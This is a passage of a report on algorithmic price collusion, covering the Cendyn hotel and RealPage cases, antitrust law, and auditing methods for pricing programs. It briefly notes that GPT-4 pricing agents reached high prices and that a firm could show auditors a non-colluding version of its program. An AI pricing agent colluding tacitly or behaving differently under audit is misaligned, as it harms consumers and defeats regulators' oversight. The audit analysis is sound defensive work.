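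Sharing data can also change rents without collusion, because a landlord who knows more about demand may choose a different rent. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) aim to separate this effect from collusion using Bayes correlated equilibrium. This concept covers every outcome in which no landlord could gain by deviating alone, whatever information the landlords have. If the model of demand and costs is right, better information alone could not explain rents outside this range.

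### Casino hotels in Atlantic City and Las Vegas

Rainmaker sold software to both landlords and casino hotels. RealPage, a supplier of property software, bought its rental program in 2017, and Cendyn, a hotel software company, bought Rainmaker in 2019. Hotel guests have since sued Cendyn and its customers in two cities.

In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*, decided on 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a lawsuit by Atlantic City hotel guests that a lower court had dismissed. Judges at this stage assume that the complaint's factual claims are true, so the claims described below are still allegations.

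According to the complaint, each hotel continuously sent its non-public prices and occupancy to Cendyn's program, which combined them with the same data from competitors and recommended room rates several times a day. The hotels accepted 90 per cent of the recommendations. They could override a recommendation, but Cendyn told them to do so only in extreme circumstances and scored them on how often they did. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 per cent while their room revenue rose by 22 per cent. In 2022, they rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them.

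These figures alone do not isolate the effect of the software. US consumer prices rose by about 14 per cent between 2019 and 2022, and a casino hotel that opened in 2018 may have drawn guests from the others.

Plaintiffs who lack direct evidence of an agreement must show parallel conduct and "plus factors". These include a motive to conspire, actions against the firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy. The Third Circuit acknowledged that, in a market with few sellers, the first two factors may only reflect firms watching each other. But it found the hotels' failure to cut rates more suspicious because their guests also gamble.

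Suppose a casino hotel sells 800 rooms at $150 and earns another $100 from each guest in the casino. Ignoring the cost of servicing rooms, a $10 rate cut is profitable if it attracts at least 34 more guests, compared with 58 if the hotel had no casino. The court saw collusion as the natural reason hotels would feel safe from being undercut, and added, "we can think of no other explanation".

Game theory offers another explanation, tacit collusion. The threat of retaliation can keep rates high without an agreement, though it has to be stronger here because casino income makes undercutting more tempting. The alleged data pooling is better evidence of an agreement. A hotel that lets rivals benefit from its confidential data takes a risk that makes little sense unless it expects something in return, and the court saw few legitimate reasons for doing so.

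The hotels argued that they had adopted the software at different times over 14 years and always kept the final say on prices. The lower court agreed. *Hotel Pricing Amici Warn Antitrust Law Must Keep Up With AI* (Mealey's) quotes the district judge's view that the complaint's sources suggested the program never used competitors' confidential data. The Third Circuit replied that guests could not be expected to explain proprietary software before they had access to the evidence. It also said the alleged conspiracy lay in the hotels' continued use of the program, not in when they bought it. As Baker McKenzie's *United States Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026) stresses, the court did not decide how the software worked or whether anyone broke the law.

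In the Las Vegas case, Gibson v. Cendyn, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a similar lawsuit in August 2025. The guests had by then dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, and argued only that each hotel's licence agreement with Cendyn restrained trade. The court disagreed because the licences neither obliged hotels to follow the recommendations nor led them to share confidential information, and independent decisions to buy the same software were not enough to restrain trade. Law360 reported that in December 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, and in April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to take it.

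The Third and Ninth Circuits considered different claims based on different allegations, although Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) presents the Third Circuit's Atlantic City ruling as a break from the Ninth Circuit. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the ruling could lead to Supreme Court review. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that plaintiffs can proceed if they allege that the software pooled competitors' non-public data, and that claims of an agreement between competitors fail without this allegation.

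### The RealPage settlement

In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, which has more than 80 per cent of the market for rental-pricing software according to Calder-Wang and Kim. They alleged that its programs used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents and contained features that limited rent cuts. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, and Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported on 19 May that a judge had approved the deal. Its main terms are:

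- RealPage may not use competitors' non-public data to recommend rents.
- It may train its models on non-public data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for areas smaller than a state.
- It must remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts or align competitors' rents.
- It may not survey landlords for confidential information or discuss such information at its meetings on pricing.
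- A court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains no admission of wrongdoing, and Williams reports in *DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Lawsuit With RealPage* that RealPage pays no financial penalty. In a statement published in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the company's chief executive said the software helps landlords make "informed, independent decisions".

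WSOC-TV reported that the settlement covered only the federal government's claims and that North Carolina's case was continuing. The landlord LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million. A judge approved that deal in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). In July, the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) set out a settlement with another landlord, Willow Bridge.

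The terms restrict the data the software can use and how it works, but they do not limit rents. Without current data from competitors, a program may have more difficulty detecting a rent cut, which weakens any threat to punish one. But many landlords advertise their rents, and restricting non-public data would not have stopped German petrol stations from raising their margins, because every price in that market was public.

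### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh a restraint's harms against its benefits under the "rule of reason". But agreements between competitors to fix prices are illegal "per se", without this weighing. In either case, the plaintiff must first prove an agreement, which older rulings call a "meeting of minds".

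An equilibrium test cannot establish that sellers agreed on prices, because an equilibrium depends on what the sellers do and could gain, not on how they came to do it. Two pricing programs that learned the penance rule by trial and error would pass every coalition test without any agreement between their owners. Two sellers who agree to charge high prices and then secretly undercut each other are not in equilibrium, but they have still broken the law. The Third Circuit quoted an old Supreme Court principle: "Prices are fixed when they are agreed upon".

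Courts sometimes consider the same facts as economists, but for different purposes. In a private lawsuit against RealPage, a federal court in Tennessee applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court's reasons included the landlords' staggered adoption of the software, the lack of direct communication and the absence of an enforcement mechanism, such as a way to punish price cuts. An economist would look for such a mechanism to find out whether high rents can last. The court considered its absence when deciding how closely the arrangement resembled a traditional cartel.

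EU law is somewhat broader because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Competitors can therefore break the law by knowingly replacing the risks of competition with cooperation, though they may still adapt intelligently to what rivals do. In the 1993 Wood Pulp case, the Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if no other explanation is plausible.

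The Eturas case (2016) concerned a booking system shared by Lithuanian travel agencies. Its administrator sent them a message announcing a cap on online discounts and then built the cap into the software. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the collusion unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. This rule would be much harder to apply to two programs that learn to keep prices high without contact.

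Enforcers argue that software should not excuse conduct that would be illegal if people did it. The Third Circuit quoted Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who asked whether "a guy named Bob" could collect confidential pricing strategies from all competitors and tell them what to charge. If not, she argued, an algorithm probably could not either. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, replied that businesses can share ordinary tools without forming a cartel, as when petrol stations use the same spreadsheet formula. The court accepted this point but distinguished such tools from a program that pools confidential data and coordinates most of a market.

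Defendants can also argue that good forecasts make collusion harder. The Third Circuit noted this possibility, citing research by Miklós-Thal and Tucker. In the two-seller market with the penance rule, if software predicts that demand will double all profits in the next period only, undercutting in that period gains a seller 8 instead of 4. The penance that follows still costs only 8δ, which is less than 8, so the rule no longer deters undercutting. The sellers would need a harsher punishment or a lower price while demand is high. This weakens the claim that better software always helps cartels, although the same software may help sellers detect price cuts.

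Some states have changed their laws. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits users and suppliers from coercing others to adopt the recommended price, and a coercion claim does not require proof of an agreement between competitors. The definition does not mention confidentiality, so it can cover algorithms that use public data.

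The California law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint under the state's main antitrust statute has to make an agreement plausible, but no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action, though plaintiffs still have to prove their case later. New York has gone further for rental housing. Since December 2025, landlords who knowingly set rents on the advice of software that combines data from several landlords can be treated as having made an unlawful agreement. Neither law covers programs that learn separately to keep prices high.

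### Why field data rarely reveal joint deviations

To test for joint deviations, an investigator must know what each seller would earn at prices it has never charged. Those earnings depend on demand and costs, and different assumptions about costs can lead to opposite conclusions. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, suppose an investigator knows the demand exactly and sees both sellers charge 1.78, but does not know their costs. If the cost per unit is about 1.35, then 1.78 is the competitive price and both sellers could gain by raising it together, but if the cost is about 0.32, it is the monopoly price and they could not. At the true cost of 1, the price of 1.78 lies between the competitive and monopoly prices.

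Accounting records may not show the relevant cost, because it is often an opportunity cost. For example, a landlord who lets an empty flat now gives up the chance to let it later at a higher rent. The effect of price on demand is also hard to estimate. Prices usually change for a reason, such as a concert that fills the hotels, so sales after a price increase do not directly show the effect of the increase.

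In a repeated market, the investigator also needs to know the outsiders' pricing rules. When prices are stable, only one or a few of the 225 states in the market of Calvano and colleagues would occur, so the investigator could learn little from past prices about responses in the other states. Statistical screens, which search price data for unusual patterns, have the same limitation.

The hotels' overrides could provide some of the missing evidence. If the Atlantic City case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs may obtain a record of every recommendation and override. They could examine whether hotels that undercut the recommended rate earned more, and whether the program later lowered its recommendations to competitors. But most overrides would be unilateral deviations. If each hotel independently overrode 10 per cent of recommendations, two particular hotels would do so together only 1 per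 cent of the time, and three only 0.1 per cent. Many of these joint overrides would probably coincide with unusual events, so the resulting profits would be weak evidence of what the same hotels could gain on an ordinary night.

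## Tests an auditor can run, and which deviations they cover

An auditor can test for suspicious conduct without knowing what every group of sellers could gain. The tests range from simple price statistics to experiments on the pricing programs. Most cover only unilateral deviations, and several exclude retaliation by design.

### Price and variance screens

In 2008, the economist Joseph Harrington surveyed statistical screens, which look for patterns that are more common under collusion than under competition. Typical warning signs are prices that rise without a matching rise in costs and prices that become unusually stable. Stability is suspicious because a cartel that adjusts its price to every change in costs risks misunderstandings among its members.

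The auditor needs only a series of prices, preferably with some information on costs, and compares averages and variances over time or with similar markets. This comparison does not cover any deviation, because it does not estimate what a seller could earn at another price. A pass means only that the data lack the pattern the auditor looked for. The test has no general error rate, because the rate depends on how often markets without collusion show the same pattern. When demand is constant, for example, competing programs may settle on a constant price, just as colluding programs may.

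A well-known screen could help a cartel, because members have one more reason not to cheat if cheating would trigger an investigation. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, attribute this concern to Harrington and to Philippe Cyrenne, and respond that cartels cannot exploit a test in this way if it makes no assumptions about what bidders know.

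### Testing bids against competitive behaviour

Chassang and colleagues developed such tests for auctions in which firms submit sealed bids for public works and the lowest bid wins. Their data cover 7,111 city auctions and 78,272 national auctions in Japan. For each bidder, they calculated the gap between its bid and the lowest rival bid as a share of the reserve price (the most the buyer will pay). Very few gaps were close to zero, so winners usually bid well below the next firm.

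This pattern is suspicious because such a winner could have asked for more. If a firm can raise all its bids by 1 per cent and lose much less than 1 per cent of its contracts, doing so increases its profit whatever its costs are. Competing firms would already have raised their bids, so the auditor can reject competition without estimating costs.

Auditors can also test whether a firm would have gained by bidding less. A 2 per cent cut would have increased a firm's chance of winning by 349 per cent in the city auctions and 307 per cent in the national ones. These figures imply that such a cut pays if the firm's profit margin is more than about 2.7 per cent of its bid. Chassang and colleagues found that testing cuts usually revealed more than testing increases, and that testing both revealed more than testing either alone.

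Firms can fail these tests without colluding, but other evidence also suggests collusion. The gap was more pronounced among high bids than among low ones. Japan's competition authority had accused four bidding rings in the national data, and the gap disappeared in three of them after its investigation began. The firms in the fourth at first denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time.

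The tests allow for almost any private information, which makes false accusations less likely but also lets some collusion go undetected. They assume that winning a contract does not change a firm's later costs, as it might if the firm had limited capacity. They cover unilateral deviations within a single auction and do not account for any later punishment.

Other tests compare bidders with each other. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2021) examines auctions with nearly equal bids. Under competition, narrow winners and narrow losers should be alike. If narrow losers are much more likely to have won recently, the firms may be taking turns.

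### Regret audits

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, extend the idea of testing for unused gains to pricing programs. They call a seller non-collusive if its prices are approximately the best responses to the market it faces. To measure this, they use swap regret, the amount a seller would have gained in hindsight by consistently replacing each price it chose with some other price. For a seller with unit cost c over T rounds, it equals

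max over σ of (1/T) · Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) · xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) · xₜ(pₜ)].

Here pₜ is the price in round t, xₜ(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold at price p in that round, and σ assigns a replacement to each price. The rivals' prices stay as they were.

In the two-seller table, a seller that prices low alongside its rival has no regret, because a high price would have earned it 2 instead of 6. If both price high, each has a regret of 4 per period, because a low price would have earned it 14 instead of 10. The regret calculation leaves out retaliation. A cartel that follows the penance rule therefore fails the audit however well its punishments work, while competitive pricing passes.

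A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues show why this is not enough, using an example market where sellers A and B have costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Buyers value each product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buy the one that gives them the larger surplus, or neither if both prices exceed their values. The competitive prices are about 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B.

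Suppose B charges 0.66, and A can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. A charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. It earns about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.177 it would earn from the best single price, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. But charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66 would have earned it another 0.013 per buyer. An auditor who measures swap regret can therefore detect that A is not competing for the buyers with high valuations.

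The definition still allows sellers to respond to shared information. For instance, hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays, as long as each hotel's weekday price is its best response to weekday demand.

### Estimating regret from one seller's record

The auditor sees what a seller sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at other prices. Hartline and colleagues solve this by having the program choose its prices partly at random. In each round, the seller records the probability of each price, the price it charged and its sales. The auditor divides the sales at each price by that price's probability, so that rare prices count for more. The resulting estimates of what the seller would have sold at each price are correct on average.

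Suppose B charges 0.65, while A charges 0.60 with 95 per cent probability and 0.50 with 5 per cent probability. The expected record over 10,000 rounds is as follows.

| A's price | Rounds | Sales | Estimated sales if A always charged this price | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9,500 | 3,218 | 3,387 | 0.169 |
| 0.50 | 500 | 219 | 4,380 | 0.175 |

In each round where A charged 0.60, it would have earned about 0.006 more by charging 0.50. But A tried the lower price only 500 times, so chance alone typically shifts the estimated profit at that price by about 0.009. Reducing this error to 0.001 would take about 800,000 rounds.

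To guard against such errors, the auditor adds a safety margin to the estimated regret and passes the seller if the total is at most 2r, where r is the target level of regret. With enough data, a seller whose regret is at most r passes with a probability of at least 1 − α, and one whose regret is at least 2r fails with the same probability. Between r and 2r, there is no guarantee. A sufficient number of rounds is

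T = 2 · ln(2k²/α) · (k·p̄/r)² · (1/q + 1)²,

where k is the number of prices, p̄ the highest price and q the lowest probability with which the program chooses any price. With ten prices up to 1, q = 0.01, r = 0.01 and α = 0.05, this comes to about 170 billion rounds, or more than 5,000 years at one price per second. The formula covers the worst case, and a smaller sample may be accurate enough in practice. But the safety margin rests on the same worst case, so even a competitive seller fails if it has too little data. More frequent experiments shorten the audit, but they cost the seller profit and can themselves add to its regret.

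*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that the program try every price. If the program never charges a particular price, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price the program did try. If the program tried no lower price, the auditor assumes the highest possible sales. Both assumptions count against the seller. If a program changes its behaviour slowly enough, the auditor can also estimate its price probabilities from the prices it charged.

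### How high prices can pass a regret audit

The auditor often does not know a seller's cost, so it gives the seller the benefit of the doubt and uses the plausible cost that produces the lowest regret. If A's cost in the last example were 0.25 instead of 0.1, A would earn 0.119 per round at a price of 0.60 and only 0.110 at 0.50, so the higher price would be competitive.

Hartline and colleagues confirmed the problem in simulations with simple Q-learning programs, which usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor found a cost of 0.3 plausible. Auditors can address this by investigating costs separately. Suppliers of pricing software could also record the cost each client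 enters.

High prices can also survive if only one seller has low regret. In the model by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the learner would pass the audit but the optimiser would fail, so an authority has to audit every seller. If all of them have vanishing swap regret, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game, in which no seller gains by replacing any price that a shared signal indicates. Low best-in-hindsight regret does not guarantee this. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which both sellers have almost no such regret, yet both charge and earn more than in any correlated equilibrium.

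Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that tests of one agent's prices alone can miss coordination visible only across agents.

A failed audit does not prove collusion, because a seller that prices badly also has high regret. Hartline and colleagues still consider it reasonable to prohibit such pricing, because programs with low regret are readily available. The verdict applies only to the record audited, not to the program in general. A seller that chooses at random between a collusive and a competitive program passes whenever it runs the competitive one.

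Audits of this kind are an alternative to banning all exchange of information between programs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that, in some games, programs that learn to make full use of past play cannot avoid generating information valuable to them. A complete ban could therefore rule out programs that would have learned to compete. Because the proof uses specially constructed games, it is a reason to avoid a blanket ban but doesn't count against restrictions on pooling confidential data.

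### Monitoring agents as they play

A regret audit examines a completed record. If an authority instead repeats an ordinary test every day, it will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) gives a test that avoids this problem and that an auditor can check after every round.

The auditor keeps an imaginary betting account for each player and each alternative action, starting at 1. After each round, the auditor multiplies the account by 1 + λ × gain, where λ is the size of the bet and the gain is what the alternative would have added to the player's payoff, with all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the players are in equilibrium, no account can grow on average. The auditor raises an alarm when any account reaches K/α, where K is the total number of actions across all players. The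 probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α.

In the two-seller table, payoffs range from 2 to 14, so undercutting a high price gains 4/12, or 1/3, of the payoff range. With λ = 1/3, the account for the low price grows by 11 per cent per round while both sellers price high. With α = 0.05, the alarm threshold is 4/0.05 = 80, which the account reaches after 42 rounds. If both sellers price low, the account for the high price shrinks.

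Smaller gains take longer to detect. With two sellers, 15 prices each and a gain of 5 per cent of the payoff range, the average detection time is at most about 54,000 rounds, even if the auditor does not know the right λ in advance.

The test covers unilateral deviations, and the auditor must know what each alternative action would have earned. It also assumes that the agents draw their actions from the same distribution in every round, regardless of what happened before. Agents that reward and punish one another violate this assumption, so the error guarantee does not apply to them. An alarm shows a departure from one-shot equilibrium, but the conduct may still be an equilibrium of the repeated game.

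### Strategy graphs

An auditor who can query the pricing programs can examine punishment directly. Eschenbaum and Meylahn do this by turning two programs' pricing rules into a graph. Each point is a pair of last-period prices, and an arrow leads from it to the pair the programs would charge next. Following the arrows from any point eventually leads to a price pair that repeats or to a cycle of several pairs.

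Their smallest example has two sellers and three prices, which gives nine states. In one competitive equilibrium, all nine states lead straight to the one in which both sellers price low. In one collusive equilibrium, both sellers price high, and seven of the other eight states lead first to the state in which both price low, which then leads back to high prices.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure such bottlenecks by maximum betweenness. For each state outside the final destination, they count the states whose path back passes through it, and the maximum betweenness is the largest of these counts. It is 1 in the competitive example and 8 in the collusive one. They also count the arrows that lead directly into the destination, including its own. There are 9 in the competitive example and 2 in the collusive one.

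They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs in the 15-price market of Calvano and colleagues, with discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. The average profit index rose from 0.20 at the lowest discount factor to 0.65 at the highest. The table shows each measure's correlation with the index, where +1 or −1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

| Measure | Correlation with the profit index |
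|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | +0.67 |
| Arrows into the destination | −0.67 |
| Average number of steps to the destination | +0.57 |
| Share of states that lead to the main destination | +0.14 |
| Number of separate destinations | −0.13 |

With a correlation of 0.67, the measure accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation in the index. The two strongest measures also worked for another learning algorithm and for programs matched with new partners, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.69 in absolute value. The measures are useful for choosing which programs to investigate, but not for judging a particular pair. Eschenbaum and Meylahn give no pass threshold or error rates.

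The auditor needs each program's response in every state, but not past prices, source code, or estimates of demand or costs. With 15 prices and one period of memory, two sellers have 225 states and five sellers have 759,375. Two sellers that remember two periods have 50,625. Testing only a sample of states would take less work but could miss the bottleneck. The auditor must also confirm that the program it tests is the one the seller uses. Otherwise a firm could submit a version that does not collude, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in emissions tests. The monitoring method of Gauthier and colleagues might help, because they extend it to checking whether agents follow a specified policy.

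The graph contains no profits, so it cannot show whether a punishment deters a price cut. It can also miss cartels that punish by reverting permanently to low prices, because their high-price state may be isolated while most other states lead to low prices. This was true of 27 of the 28 equilibria that looked competitive in the three-price market.

### A coalition audit

None of these tests calculates what a group of sellers could gain by deviating together. The following procedure would, but it is new to this report and no one has tried it in a real market.

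1. Estimate demand and each seller's costs.
2. Recover the pricing rules by questioning copies of the programs in every relevant state.
3. For each seller, calculate the gain from changing its price while rivals' prices stay fixed, and then the gain from its best long-term plan when rivals respond by their rules.
4. For each plausible coalition, use the linear program described earlier to find the largest gain that every member could obtain.
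5. Compare these gains with the profit index.

Suppose two sellers in the market of Calvano and colleagues both charge either the competitive price or 1.78, a typical price in that experiment.

| | Both charge 1.47 | Both charge 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit index** | 0 | 0.87 |
| **Gain from one price change, rival's price fixed** | none | 10% |
| **Gain for each if both charge the monopoly price** | 51% | 4.5% |

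The unilateral gain at fixed prices ranks the two cases correctly, unlike the joint gain, because it shows that the sellers at 1.78 are not best responding to each other's current prices.

Whether the best long-term plan is profitable helps to explain why prices are high. If it isn't profitable once the rival responds, the programs' reactions deter undercutting. If it is, as it usually was for the programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained, the high prices depend on nobody finding the plan.

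With three or more sellers, an authority could also use the gains of pairs and larger groups to judge whether a cartel is likely to break up on its own. If coalition members can pay one another, the auditor could replace the smallest gain with the average gain that Liu and colleagues use.

### What limits the audit: data or computation

In a simulation with two or three sellers, neither is a serious obstacle. In a real market of that size, the first problem is missing data on costs and on how the programs would respond in states that have not occurred. More computing power cannot supply that data.

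When many sellers all compete with one another, computation becomes the main obstacle, even if the auditor knows every payoff. With five sellers and 15 prices, extending the test by Gauthier and colleagues to the average gains of coalitions would raise the number of accounts from 75 to about a million. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of this number, so for a gain of 5 per cent of the payoff range, the bound on detection time would less than double. But with 20 sellers, there would be more than 10²⁴ accounts, far too many to update. Much less computation is needed in sparse markets, where each seller competes with only a few others.

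The language-model agents in Fish and colleagues' study could see up to 100 periods of prices. With only 15 possible prices, two sellers could produce about 10²³⁵ different price histories of that length, and the agents' written plans would add still more states. An auditor could question such agents in selected situations, but could not list their complete rules or show that no deviation was profitable.

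### Does computational hardness protect colluders?

Strong equilibria are hard to find, but pricing agents can collude without determining whether one exists. Like the Q-learning programs and GPT-4 agents in the experiments, they can adjust their prices in response to profit and reach high prices that may not be an equilibrium of any kind.

The difficulty of computing an equilibrium is also a poor guide to what agents learn. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that Nash equilibria are intractable to compute in general, yet Q-learning programs can learn to sustain high prices through a pattern like tit-for-tat, in which each seller responds to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price. Conversely, the 2026 paper by Hartline and colleagues describes a kind of equilibrium that a computer can find in polynomial time but that a broad class of learning programs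 does not reach in some games.

A cartel could even last longer if profitable joint deviations are hard to find. In the 24-player game described earlier, only a coalition of 17 could profit from leaving the equilibrium. If members of a large cartel faced a similar problem, they might never find the joint price cut that would benefit them, and the cartel would survive even though it fails the formal test.

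Computational hardness could also protect colluders from detection, depending on what the authority has to prove. Certifying that no coalition can gain may be infeasible in a large market, but an authority rarely needs to do this, since competitive sellers would usually fail the test anyway. To show that a price is not a competitive response, the authority needs to find only one profitable unilateral deviation. Once the data are available, a regret audit can do this in polynomial time by comparing each pair of prices.

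A few colluders among many sellers can still be hard to detect when the evidence lies in how their prices move together. Twenty sellers form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million coalitions in all. Testing every coalition takes a lot of computation and produces false alarms unless the auditor requires stronger evidence for each. Information from outside the price data, such as a shared software supplier, can narrow the search to a few groups. In practice, unknown costs, short records and lack of access to the programs therefore hinder detection more often than the worst-case complexity of strong equilibria does.

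| Test | Deviation covered | Data needed | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and variance screens | None | Prices, preferably costs | The market does or does not deserve a closer look |
| Tests of bids against competition | Unilateral, within one auction | All bids and reserve prices | Failure: some bids are not competitive. Pass: the data do not rule out competition |
| Bid-rotation test | None; compares narrow winners and losers | Bids and each firm's past wins | Contracts do or do not follow a pattern that competition is unlikely to produce |
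| Regret audit | Unilateral replacement of each price, rivals' prices fixed | One seller's prices, price probabilities and sales, and a range of costs | Pass: the prices are close to best responses at some plausible cost. Failure: they are not, or the data are too few |
| Sequential test | Unilateral, rivals' actions fixed | Every action and the payoffs of the alternatives | Alarm: play is not a one-shot equilibrium, if rounds are independent |
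| Strategy graph | Traces responses after any deviation, but not profits | Each program's response in every state | The rules do or do not resemble those of programs that punish and return to high prices |
| Coalition audit | Unilateral and joint, with outsiders' responses | Demand, costs and complete pricing rules | Which sellers or groups could gain, and whether retaliation deters them; competitiveness only together with the price level |
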